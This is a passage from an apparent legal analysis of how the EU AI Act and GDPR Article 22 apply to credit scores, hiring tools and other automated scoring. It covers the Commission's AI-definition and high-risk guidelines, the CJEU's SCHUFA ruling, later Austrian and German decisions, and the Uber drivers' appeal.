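The points table is outside the Act because of the word "infers". The European Commission applies the word mainly to how a system is built. The builder must have used a technique by which the system works out how to get from input to output. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning, which could cover any program that turns an input into an output, including a spreadsheet. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists two families of such techniques. Machine learning works out the method from data, while logic- and knowledge-based approaches draw conclusions from facts and rules that experts have encoded.

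The Act's definition of AI does not require a system to adapt, so it includes a neural network that a vendor trained once and then froze. The French and EU rulings on self-learning algorithms seem not to cover such a network.

The second family of techniques is harder to define. Recital 12 excludes systems based on rules that people alone defined, but people also write the rules of an expert system. The difference may be that an expert system combines its rules to reach conclusions nobody wrote down, whereas the points table only adds up points. But the European Commission does not apply any such distinction consistently. It counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI but later mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". It lists search methods among the AI techniques, then excludes a chess program that searches through possible moves. *The Commission's guidelines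 on AI systems* (2025), published on the law-firm blog Data Protection Report, finds no obvious logic behind the examples, and that criticism seems fair.

### The simple systems left out

The European Commission describes four groups of software that fall outside the definition, some of which it accepts can infer "in a narrow manner":

- Systems for improving mathematical optimisation, such as a learned shortcut that speeds up part of a weather simulation.
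- Basic data processing, which follows fixed instructions. Examples are a database filter, standard spreadsheet software without AI features, and a dashboard of sales figures.
- Classical heuristics, meaning rules of thumb that a programmer wrote, as in the chess program.
- Simple prediction systems, whose performance a basic statistical rule can match. One example uses last week's average temperature to predict tomorrow's.

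On this account, Robodebt's division of a year's income by 26 is basic data processing. Annex III lists decisions on benefits, but it would not cover a European benefits office that used the same formula, because the formula would not meet the Act's definition of AI.

The Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically and says that an exhaustive list of covered systems is impossible. That is sensible given how varied software is, but it weakens the main argument for a technical definition, that a vendor can easily check whether a product meets it before the first sale.

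### Credit scorecards and logistic regression

Whether the definition covers ordinary credit scores is the most important dispute about it. Many lenders build their scorecards with logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a borrower will default. The lender starts with records of past borrowers, including who defaulted. It chooses the facts to use, and a fitting procedure finds the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. With two facts about each borrower, the result might be:

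- score = −2 + 1.4 × (1 if the borrower missed a payment last year, otherwise 0) − 0.1 × (years in the current job)
- probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Someone with four years in the job and a missed payment gets a score of −1, which means a 27 percent chance of default. Without the missed payment, the score is −2.4 and the chance is 8 percent. The lender can convert the weights into whole points and print them as a table much like the hiring manager's, except that the numbers come from data.

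In paragraph 42 of the guidelines, the Commission excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation or speed up established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". One can read this as excluding regression models themselves or only software that helps with the calculations.

The drafting history favours lenders. On 5 February 2025, Bertuzzi, a journalist at the news service MLex, reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* that a dispute between Commission departments over logistic regression in credit scoring had delayed the guidelines. The guidelines came out the next day, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* that they excluded systems based on logistic regression from the definition. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, says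 that it and other financial groups helped move the Commission towards a narrower interpretation.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, argues for the other reading in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). Its case has three parts:

- Paragraph 42 is about optimisation, and the Commission goes on to distinguish improving a system's computing performance from adjusting its "decision making models". A regression that helps decide who gets a benefit does the latter.
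- Under recital 12, a system goes beyond basic data processing if it enables "learning, reasoning or modelling". ICCL reads these as alternatives, so any one of them is enough. The Commission accepts that the models in paragraph 42 can infer but still calls what they do basic data processing.
- The Commission treats long-established use as a sign that a method is only basic data processing. ICCL replies that the age of a method is irrelevant.

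ICCL has the stronger argument about the Act itself. A regression learns its weights from data, and the Commission's worked examples in this passage, a weather simulation and a satellite network, are unrelated to lending. But the remark about long use makes most sense if the Commission meant regression itself, and the Commission kept the disputed passages when it formally adopted the guidelines in July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

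Leaseurope argues that regression models are interpretable, do not change after deployment and have a long record in credit scoring, so including them in the definition would burden firms that already use transparent methods. Whether the models change matters little, because adaptation is optional under the definition. Interpretability is a better argument and could justify lighter duties for such models, but lenders using an interpretable model can still turn down the wrong people. Leaseurope also calls logistic regression a "rule-based" model, although its weights are learned from data.

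The exclusion would also be hard to limit. In *The EU AI Act and Its Implications for Credit Risk Models* (2025), the consultancy Advisense thinks that a regression with hand-picked variables and fixed weights is probably outside the definition, but that automatic selection of variables or periodic recalibration may bring it in. If so, a bank can stay outside by not updating its weights as its borrowers change, which is poor practice for a credit model. Decision trees are also at issue. The European Banking Federation's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024) groups them with logistic regression among the "traditional and straightforward" techniques behind most credit scores. Paragraph 42 does not mention them, and in a tree the data determine the structure as well as the numbers.

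The Commission did not need to exclude simple models from the definition of AI to spare harmless software, because the list of uses already does that. The Commission says that the vast majority of AI systems will have no duties under the Act. The Act would impose no duties on software that forecasts tomorrow's temperature, even if it counted as AI. The exclusion therefore mostly affects simple models that people use for something on the list, such as credit scoring. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page gives credit scoring that denies someone a loan as an example of a high-risk use.

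### Eight areas and a closed list

The uses in Annex III fall into eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services, including benefits and credit
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

A system in one of these areas is high-risk under the Annex only if it has one of the uses the Annex lists for that area. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that this list is exhaustive and that the Commission can change it only by a formal legal act, under conditions that the AI Act sets. For example, the list includes risk assessment for health insurance but not for car insurance.

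In this draft, published on 19 May 2026, the Commission interprets many of the listed uses broadly. "Evaluating" a job candidate covers scoring, ranking and qualitative judgments, and the tool need not determine who gets the job as long as it "appreciably influences" the process. For decisions about existing workers, the Commission includes cases where a manager formally decides but relies significantly on the system's output.

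The draft's credit pages classify an AI system as high-risk if it turns someone's payment behaviour and income into a number to support a decision on a mortgage or consumer loan. This holds even if a credit agency runs the system and a bank makes the decision. Under the GDPR, however, the agency's position depends on whether its score counts as a solely automated decision. The listed use excludes AI for detecting financial fraud and AI that only sets prices. The pages do not mention logistic regression, and where they discuss how to tell one AI system from another, the European Commission refers readers back to the 2025 guidelines. A bank that reads both documents will learn that credit scoring is a high-risk use, but not whether its own scorecard is AI.

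### The provider's intended purpose

Under the Act, a tool has a listed use if its provider intends it for that use, as shown in the instructions, the sales material, the provider's statements and the technical documentation. The provider must classify the tool before putting it on the market, even if nobody has used it yet.

In the draft, the European Commission says that a vendor cannot avoid the rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote those uses. The intended purpose of software also includes high-risk uses if the vendor presents it as suitable for almost anything without consistently ruling them out. This matters for general-purpose chatbots, because recruiters can use them to compare CVs even if the maker did not have hiring in mind.

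According to the European Commission, a provider also may not call its system low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", because human involvement cannot change the purpose or area for which the provider intends the system. A person's role matters only as evidence of the tool's task, for instance that the tool merely prepares material for an assessment. Otherwise, human oversight is a legal requirement for high-risk systems.

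So paying someone to click "approve" does not avoid the rules here, though it can under a "solely" test. The draft gives an example similar to the hiring tool in this comparison, software that scores and ranks applicants for recruiters, who may review and override the results. The Commission classifies it as high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the decision. A learned model that scores applicants from 0 to 100 would also be high-risk, whether the employer rejected everyone below 70 automatically or had a recruiter look at each file. The Act would impose no duties for the manager's points table in either case, because the table isn't AI.

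### The exemption for minor tasks

Without an exemption, a listed use as broad as recruitment would cover software that only books interviews. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system from the high-risk class if the system performs one of four kinds of task. The table gives examples of systems that do and do not qualify, taken from the European Commission's draft.

| Condition | Can be exempt | Not exempt |
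|---|---|---|
| (a) A narrow procedural task | Software sorts school applications by the grade applied for. | Software marks documents as "useful" or "less useful" to the person deciding. |
| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | Software flags errors or contradictions in finished work. | Software checks a decision and proposes a substantially different one. |
| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions | Software looks for inconsistencies in completed benefit checks. | Software works out criteria from past decisions and uses them to propose a new assessment. |
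| (d) A preparatory task | Software gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions. | Software recommends what to do in the applicant's case. |

A tool needs to meet only one of the four conditions to be exempt, but the Commission wants providers to interpret all four narrowly. The provider does not have to show separately that the tool is safe, and a tool that meets none of the conditions is not exempt even if it is harmless.

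The four conditions are meant to cover tools that do not "materially influence" the outcome of a decision. Recital 53 explains this as having no impact on the substance of a decision, and thereby on its outcome. Colorado's law uses the same phrase to define which systems it covers, but the EU uses it to define what an exempt system must not do. An EU provider that wants the exemption must therefore argue that its system's influence is slight.

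The Commission interprets "narrow procedural task" strictly. Putting a form into the right folder qualifies, but giving it a score or rank does not, because that involves a value judgment that affects the later assessment. Likewise, a tool that gives an official general information may be preparatory, but one that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case plays a "decisive role". The Commission bases these distinctions on the kind of output, not on how often officials follow it. That makes the rule easier to administer, because a vendor knows whether its product gives scores long before it knows what customers will do with them.

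The draft also covers recruiters who let AI write the job description and the rubric, as some did in *Resume-ing Control*. A tool that only turns a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications into a job description is exempt. A tool is high-risk if it decides which qualifications the job needs or judges CVs against the description it wrote. The European Commission notes that a description based on biased records of past hiring can disadvantage some groups before anyone has applied.

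Other examples are less convincing. A chatbot that answers an official's legal questions about a particular applicant's eligibility is high-risk, but one that supplies facts such as the applicant's age is exempt, even though that one fact can settle the claim, as with the Australian regulator's age formula. The Commission's safeguard is that the official must review the information, so that the decision does not rest solely on the chatbot.

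The exemption for software that summarises medical reports depends on a similar safeguard, since the official deciding on a healthcare benefit must review the relevant information in the reports. An official who did that every time would save little time by using the summary, and one with a long queue has a strong reason to skip the review. If the official relies on a summary that leaves out the one finding supporting the claim, the tool has changed the outcome. Human review helps to take this system out of the high-risk class, which is in tension with the rule that adding a person is not enough. The provider can write the review into its instructions but will not be there to see whether officials do it.

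### Profiling always removes the exemption

Even a tool that meets one of the four conditions stays high-risk if it profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which the European Commission breaks into three parts: the processing must be automated, it must use personal data, and its purpose must be to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work, reliability or health. Merely grouping people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may involve no prediction or judgment about them.

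The Commission's example is a tool that checks whether hiring decisions depart from an employer's earlier pattern, which could qualify for the exemption under condition (c). If the tool does this by evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics, it profiles them and loses the exemption. So a tool can be high-risk because it profiles the people making the decisions, even if it never scores an applicant.

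This rule makes many borderline cases easy. Nearly any software that scores an applicant for reliability or likely performance is profiling that person, so its provider need not work out whether the score influences anyone. The exemption is left mainly for tools that handle files, appointments and text. The EU's existing definition of profiling is based on function rather than technology, so it could cover a points table that rates applicants' suitability. However, the AI Act applies that definition only to systems that already count as AI.

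### Split systems and linked agents

A vendor could try to use the exemption by splitting a product into small parts. It might sell the hiring tool as three AI modules: one extracts facts from CVs, one compares them with the job description, and one puts the files in order. It could then describe the first as procedural and the last as simple sorting.

The European Commission would judge the three modules together. If their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about a person, they count as a single high-risk system, and an exemption that one module might have had on its own no longer applies. The same goes for AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of linked actions, when those actions together serve a listed use. A function keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its outputs do not materially influence how an individual case is handled.

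This is one of the strongest parts of the draft, because many products that recruiters use are already chains of small steps. But an employer may buy the modules from three companies and connect them itself, in a combination that no vendor intended. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. Those duties would then fall on the employer, which did not build any of the modules and may know little about how they work. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

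The other problem is a chain that includes non-AI software. An employer could have a language model extract each applicant's degree, experience and certificates from a CV and pass them to the manager's points table. The rule on split systems refers to several AI systems forming a larger one, and the table is not AI. The language model's vendor could also argue that the draft exempts software which organises information from CVs in a database for recruiters to search. The better view is that the exemption should not apply, since the extracted facts feed directly into a score that decides who gets an interview, but the draft leaves room to argue. If the vendor won, no part of the employer's automated hiring system would carry high-risk duties.

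### Who decides, and who can check

Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. They save money if it does, and the conditions contain words such as "narrow" and "preparatory" that can be interpreted generously. According to the European Commission, the Act addresses this problem by requiring providers to document their assessment before the sale, including which condition they rely on and why the system does no profiling. They must also register the system in an EU database. An authority can ask for the assessment at any time, reclassify the system, and impose a penalty if the provider misclassified it to get round the rules.

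Lawmakers simplified the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They reduced the information that providers must enter in the register but kept the duty to register, which they called "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability. An employer can therefore look up a tool it is thinking of buying and see whether the vendor claimed an exemption. New York City's hiring law gives outsiders no comparable way to check.

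The duty to register an exempt system applies only to providers who accept that their product is AI and has a listed use. A lender that concludes its regression is not an AI system does not have to register that conclusion. An outsider who finds no entry cannot tell whether the lender uses a hand-written table, relies on the generous reading of paragraph 42 or has ignored the law. Whether a product is AI is the least certain of the Act's three conditions, and it also leaves the weakest public record. A duty to register simple scoring tools with a listed use would help more than further examples of what inference means.

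Classifying a tool before anyone uses it also has drawbacks. An employer may buy a ranking tool and ignore the rankings, yet the vendor still has all the duties. Another may use a writing assistant that its maker never meant for hiring to reject half the applicants. The draft sometimes relies on facts that a vendor can only guess at. In one example, software gives job applicants a risk rating, and the European Commission notes that "in practice" the rating heavily influences who advances, although a person formally reviews each file.

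Classifying a system before it is used still lets a provider fix a biased model before it affects any applicants, whereas a test based on actual use could only apply after some had been rejected. A vendor that pays to comply when its customer ignores the ranking loses some money, but the software could have harmed applicants if the next customer had relied on it. The more serious failure is the writing assistant that an employer uses to assess applicants, where the Act depends on the employer recognising that it has become a provider.

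### When the rules begin

The definition of an AI system has applied since 2 February 2025, together with the Act's first prohibitions. The high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III were due on 2 August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies that will supervise the rules.

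The Commission was also late with its guidelines on high-risk systems, which were due by 2 February 2026. It published only a draft in May (IAPP, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). Consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (*Draft high-risk guidelines*, 2026). It appears not to have done so by early December 2026, so the rules on split systems, scores and human involvement could still change. The final version will not bind courts either.

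A system already on the market when the high-risk rules begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although the European Commission says that providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This adds to the incentive that Advisense's reading gives private lenders to leave old scorecards unchanged. A bank that does so can argue that its scorecard isn't AI or, if that fails, that it predates the rules.

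## SCHUFA: when a credit score counts as the decision

A lender whose scorecard falls outside the AI Act still has to comply with the EU's data protection law, which applies whether or not the score comes from AI. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A neural network, a regression and a points table in a spreadsheet can all be automated processing. It is harder to establish that a decision was based "solely" on it, because a lender can usually say that a loan officer made the decision, and the company that calculated the score can say that the lender did. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on the second of these arguments.

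### The agency that said it decided nothing

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells its clients how likely people are to pay. It assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics, looks at how that group behaved, and gives its prediction as a probability, called a score. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her.

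OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. In October 2018 OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

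SCHUFA's obligations depended on which company had made the decision. A company that makes solely automated decisions may do so only in three situations, and it must give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" if they ask. If the lender alone had decided, neither rule applied to SCHUFA. Both might apply to the lender, but it could not explain the score because it had never seen how SCHUFA calculated it.

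SCHUFA also argued that the questions no longer mattered, because it had given OQ enough information and had already erased the score. The CJEU answered them anyway on 7 December 2023.

### Three conditions, and where the loan officer went

The Court divided Article 22(1) into three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. There is a "decision".
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling.
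3. The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them similarly significantly.

On the first, the Court read "decision" broadly. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble says that a decision may include a "measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court concluded that the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness can be a decision. This is almost the reverse of the approach in *Pintarich*, where the majority of the Australian court required a human mental process.

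The Court dealt with the second condition in one paragraph. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Court treated that as enough to meet the condition. This is the shortest step in the reasoning and probably the most important, because if the score is the decision, a loan officer who becomes involved afterwards cannot make that decision any less automated.

The lender's behaviour matters only at the third condition. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. The CJEU held that such a score at the very least affects the person significantly. The refusal rate is therefore evidence of the score's effect on people. It does not show that nobody at the bank looked at the file, and the CJEU's reasoning does not require proof of that.

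Under the resulting test, an agency's automated calculation of a person's score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person.

The Court supported this with an argument about the law's purpose. If the score were only a preparatory step, the agency would escape the requirements of Article 22 even though its score largely determined the outcome. The right to an explanation would also be ineffective, because the agency would not have to give one and the lender generally could not. The Court called this a risk of circumvention and a gap in legal protection.

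An agency covered by the test may not produce the score unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The CJEU described this as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

The ruling does not depend on whether a score is produced by AI. The judgment describes SCHUFA's methods only as "mathematical and statistical procedures", and the Court had no reason to ask whether the weights came from data or from a person. A logistic regression, which may or may not count as AI under the AI Act, is covered by the ruling if lenders rely on it strongly enough.

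### How strong is "strongly"?

The judgment describes the score's role in several ways, some more demanding than others. The bank "draws strongly" on the score, a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases, and the score "plays a determining role". In ordinary English, a person can draw strongly on advice and still reject it fairly often, but advice that is often rejected can hardly be said to determine the result. German was the language of the case, and the German phrase for "draws strongly", which Austrian judges have since quoted, is *maßgeblich geleitet*, roughly "decisively guided". That is closer to "determining", so a lawyer who reads only the English version may think the test covers more than it does.

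Even when a bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score, the credit agency may have made a decision about some of the bank's applicants and not others. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications, of which 200 come with a score below its preferred level. It refuses 195 of those 200. It also refuses 240 of the other 800 because their incomes are too low. On the Wiesbaden court's reasoning, the score is decisive for the people in the first group. For someone in the second group with an excellent score and a small income, the score did not determine the outcome.

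Now suppose that 150 of the 195 had incomes so low that the bank would have refused them without any score. The score then changed the result for 45 people, although the refusal rate is still 97.5 percent. The Court took the Wiesbaden court's findings as given, so it did not have to choose between counting refusals and asking what would have happened without the score. The refusal rate is much easier to prove. The second test is fairer to the agency, but it needs evidence from the bank about every file.

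A further limit is the number of companies involved. The CJEU tied its concern about a gap in legal protection to a situation with "three stakeholders": the person, the agency and the lender. The gap is smaller when a bank builds its own scorecard for its own loan officer, because the bank knows the weights and can explain them. On a cautious reading, such a bank could still argue that its decision is not "solely" automated if the officer plays a real part. An agency's clients might then buy the raw payment history instead of the score and calculate their own scores. On a bolder reading, profiling can be the decision wherever someone relies on it heavily, even within one organisation. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court took that view two weeks after the judgment, in a case about an algorithm for sorting jobseekers.

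This matters for the hiring tool because a vendor that scores applicants on an employer's instructions is usually a "processor" under the GDPR, meaning that it handles data on behalf of the "controller", the company that decides why and how to use them. SCHUFA was itself a controller. If the vendor is only a processor, there may be no third party to draw strongly on its score, and the question is again whether the recruiter takes a real part in the decision.

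### Who can carry the duty

The obvious complaint about the ruling is that it makes an agency's legal position depend on what other companies do. An agency sends the same score to a bank, a phone company and an online shop. The bank may refuse almost everyone below a threshold, the phone company may ask for a deposit, and the shop may look at the score only for large orders. Each can change its practice without telling the agency. The knowledge and the powers that Article 22 assumes in one company are in fact split between two:

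| | Credit agency | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the factors and weights behind the score | Yes | Usually not |
| Can correct wrong data behind the score | Yes | No |
| Knows how much the score counted | Only if the lender tells it | Yes |
| Can reverse the refusal | No | Yes |
| Has or is negotiating a contract with the person | Usually not | Yes |

The first two rows support the Court. OQ wanted her low score explained and mistakes removed, and only SCHUFA could do either. Making the lender solely responsible would have required it to give an explanation it didn't have. SCHUFA can also find out more about how its scores are used than the complaint implies. It writes the contracts under which it sells them, so it can require clients to report how they use them. And because its income depends on lenders relying on its predictions, it probably has a fair idea how much they do.

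The other rows support the critics. Where an exception based on a contract or on consent applies, people have the right to a human review and to contest the decision. An agency can have someone recheck the score, but it can't make the bank lend. A contract clause telling clients not to rely too heavily on the score would not help much either, because the test concerns what clients actually do, and they could ignore the clause.

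Holding both companies responsible, each for the part it controls, would have been neater. The CJEU did not rule this out, since it accepted that the lender's own act might also fall under Article 22. In practice, the authorities have moved in that direction.

### What an explanation must contain

In C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU ruled on what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's finances as too weak. The Court held that the agency must explain, in a form the customer can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach that result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell the customer how far different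 data would have changed the result.

In the earlier scorecard example, a missed payment raised a borrower's chance of default from 8 to 27 percent. An agency could tell the borrower this, and most people would understand it. A borrower who had in fact paid on time would know what to dispute.

It would also reveal part of the formula. In a logistic regression, the weight of a factor is the change it makes in the logarithm of the odds. The odds of default are 0.27/0.73 with the missed payment and 0.08/0.92 without it. Their logarithms are about −1.0 and −2.4, so the weight on a missed payment is about 1.4. A few customers who compared their letters could recover much of the scorecard. So for simple models, it is hard to give a good explanation and keep the formula secret.

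The Court held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the customer's interests against the company's. National law may not automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Today, SCHUFA's refusal to give OQ the factors and weights would therefore not be final.

This duty applies whether or not the software learned its rules.

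### Two easy cases for the authorities

Regulators have used the SCHUFA ruling against another credit agency. In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority decided a case brought with the help of the privacy campaign group noyb. A consumer had applied online for a contract with the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft, which confirmed the application and then rejected it about a minute later. The authority reconstructed the process and found that no person had taken part and that a score from the credit agency KSV1870 was a decisive criterion.

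The authority treated both companies as having made automated decisions. The supplier could rely on the exception for contracts, but the authority reprimanded it for telling the consumer too little about the process. KSV1870 could not rely on any exception, because it had no contract with the consumer, no law authorised the score and the consumer had not explicitly consented. The authority prohibited it from calculating and sending scores about the consumer for use in automated decisions unless the consumer consents.

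The company that turned the customer away acted lawfully, but the company that supplied the score did not. This result, surprising at first, follows from the table above. The contract exception suits the party that makes the contract, which is almost never the agency. Relying on consent isn't easy either, because consent required to get electricity is hardly freely given.

To obey the order, KSV1870 must know which of its clients would use this person's score in an automated decision, which is difficult. It can ask them, or it can stop scoring the person altogether. Stopping would be safer for the agency, but it may leave the person without a score at a shop that expects one.

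On 30 September 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros. The company had rejected credit card applications without human intervention and had given boilerplate answers to customers who asked for the reasons.

Neither authority had to deal with a case in which a loan officer reads the file and usually follows the score. A rejection within a minute is good evidence that no person reviewed the application. The "draws strongly" test matters most when someone did, and the lender then holds the evidence of how much that person relied on the score.

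### An actual decision, not a possible one

On 11 June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, made the test harder to use. A man had asked a credit agency in April 2021 for information about the data it held on him. The agency's records included a mail-order company's query of his score on 14 April 2019. The company made such checks when considering whether to let a customer pay by invoice or in instalments, and a bad result could lead to automatic refusal of those options.

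The data protection authority and a lower court both held that the agency owed the man an explanation of the logic behind the score. The lower court reasoned that whether a contract had resulted did not matter, because the score was a decisive factor in how the company generally treated its customers. On appeal, the agency objected that perhaps having contributed "somehow, somewhere, at some time" to an automated decision could not be enough.

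The Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed and annulled the judgment. It held that the right to an explanation applies only where there is an automated decision under Article 22, and that the possibility of harm is not enough. The lower court had made no findings about a particular decision on this man. Without them, nobody could assess whether the score had decisively influenced the mail-order company or whether the outcome had significantly affected him. The score's general importance to the agency's clients could not replace those findings.

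There is a good argument for this. The CJEU's test depends on what a third party does with the score, and if the mail-order company let the man pay by invoice, there was no refusal to explain. The agency in the earlier example would also not have to treat every score it sends as a decision. On the other hand, the GDPR grants the information "at least" in the cases Article 22 covers, which leaves room for a more generous reading, and someone may want to understand a poor score before they are refused a flat or a loan because of it.

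The greater burden is proving that a score led to a decision. The man may know that he could not pay by invoice in 2019, but he can't see why. The refusal might have come from the agency's score, from another agency in the mail-order company's own group, or from the company's internal scoring. The problem also exists on a larger scale. noyb coordinated access requests by 2,440 people about another agency, CRIF, whose records showed more than 28,000 transmitted scores. Under the Austrian ruling, each of those people would still have to connect a score to a decision.

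A court could ease this without giving up the requirement. If a company looks up a score and refuses the person shortly afterwards, the court could reasonably presume that the score was decisive until the company or the agency shows otherwise, since they have the records. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof did not address how a person might prove the connection.

### Germany: a simpler score and an unfinished law

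The CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. The possible legal basis was section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which defines scoring by function, as the use of a probability about someone's future behaviour to decide on a contract. The section requires a "scientifically recognised" statistical method and demonstrably relevant data, and it forbids scores based on addresses alone. The Wiesbaden court doubted that this was enough, because the section regulates the use of a score and not its production. The distinction had seemed unimportant while everyone assumed that only the score's user made a decision. If section 31 does not authorise it, SCHUFA's scoring breaches the prohibition in Article 22 unless another exception applies.

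In early 2024 the German government proposed a new provision that would have covered both producing and using scores and barred certain data, such as information from social networks. The bill lapsed with the early election of 2025. A successor could not simply declare credit scoring lawful. The CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must include safeguards, among them a right to human intervention, and must respect the GDPR's general rules on lawful processing. Such a law also may not fix in advance the balance between the agency's interests and the individual's.

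In 2026 SCHUFA introduced a new score, which adds up points for twelve criteria, such as the age of someone's oldest credit card and any record of unpaid debts, to a total between 100 and 999. People can see how many points they get for each criterion. The new score is rather like the hiring manager's points table, although SCHUFA uses payment data to set the points.

This should make the duty in C-203/22 much easier to meet, and it lets people find mistakes before a lender does. But it doesn't affect whether the score counts as a decision. A bank that refuses nearly everyone below 500 points draws strongly on the score, however clearly SCHUFA explains it, so SCHUFA still needs an exception.

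### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 itself, as part of a digital omnibus on data rules that is separate from the omnibus that delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties. The proposal dates from 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. It would replace the "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions with a statement that such decisions may be made in the three permitted situations. It would also let a decision count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

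EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. This first change may be less serious than it sounds, because a rule that allows something "only where" certain conditions hold still forbids it everywhere else. The second change, which concerns necessity, has more practical effect. If necessity is read strictly, a bank that could afford loan officers can't claim that it needs to refuse people by machine. The Commission's wording removes that objection to automated refusals.

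Member states have resisted the first change but accepted the substance of the second. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text appeared to have dropped the restructuring of Article 22. In April the presidency, the member state then chairing the talks, explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) that its new text kept the prohibition with limited exemptions. The draft of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored the language of a right. Its preamble still allows a controller to automate a decision that a person could also have taken, though the controller should choose the less intrusive of equally effective automated methods.

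The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

None of these drafts redefines "decision" or "solely", so the "draws strongly" test would still apply. Credit agencies could gain from the exception for contracts, which covers a contract between the person and "a data controller". An agency could argue that the lender is such a controller and that the loan agreement therefore qualifies. The Austrian authority did not accept the energy contract as a basis for KSV1870's score. If the CJEU read the wording more generously, and the law no longer required that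 only a machine could have made the decision, agencies could produce most scores for lenders without consent or a special statute. They would still have to explain the scores and offer a human review.

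## When a person reviews the score: Uber and Ola drivers, and Austrian jobseekers

In the cases that the Austrian and Hamburg authorities decided, nobody at the company had looked at the customer's application before the software rejected it. Uber and Austria's public employment service, by contrast, had staff who looked at the software's output, and both argued that the staff made the decision. Courts in Amsterdam and Vienna had to determine what the staff contributed, and they reached opposite conclusions.

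### Two employees in Kraków

Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. Only one of the four messages described what the driver had allegedly done. The drivers sued, arguing that software had in effect dismissed them without meaningful human intervention or a chance to answer the accusation.

Uber replied that its process had two stages, according to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati. A program called ERAF applied dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud. Two members of Uber's risk team in Kraków then made the decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the program's findings before confirming or ruling out fraud. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that this was meaningful human intervention, according to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers. One of its members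 advised the drivers' lawyer.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in the case of three of the four drivers. It held that Uber had not shown the risk team's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The evidence had four gaps:

- Uber did not explain how the employees' work had influenced the outcome.
- Nothing showed that Uber had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side.
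- Uber did not make clear what qualifications or knowledge the employees had.
- The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had spoken to a blocked driver and then decided on the basis of that conversation, as WageIndicator's *April 2023* case summary notes.

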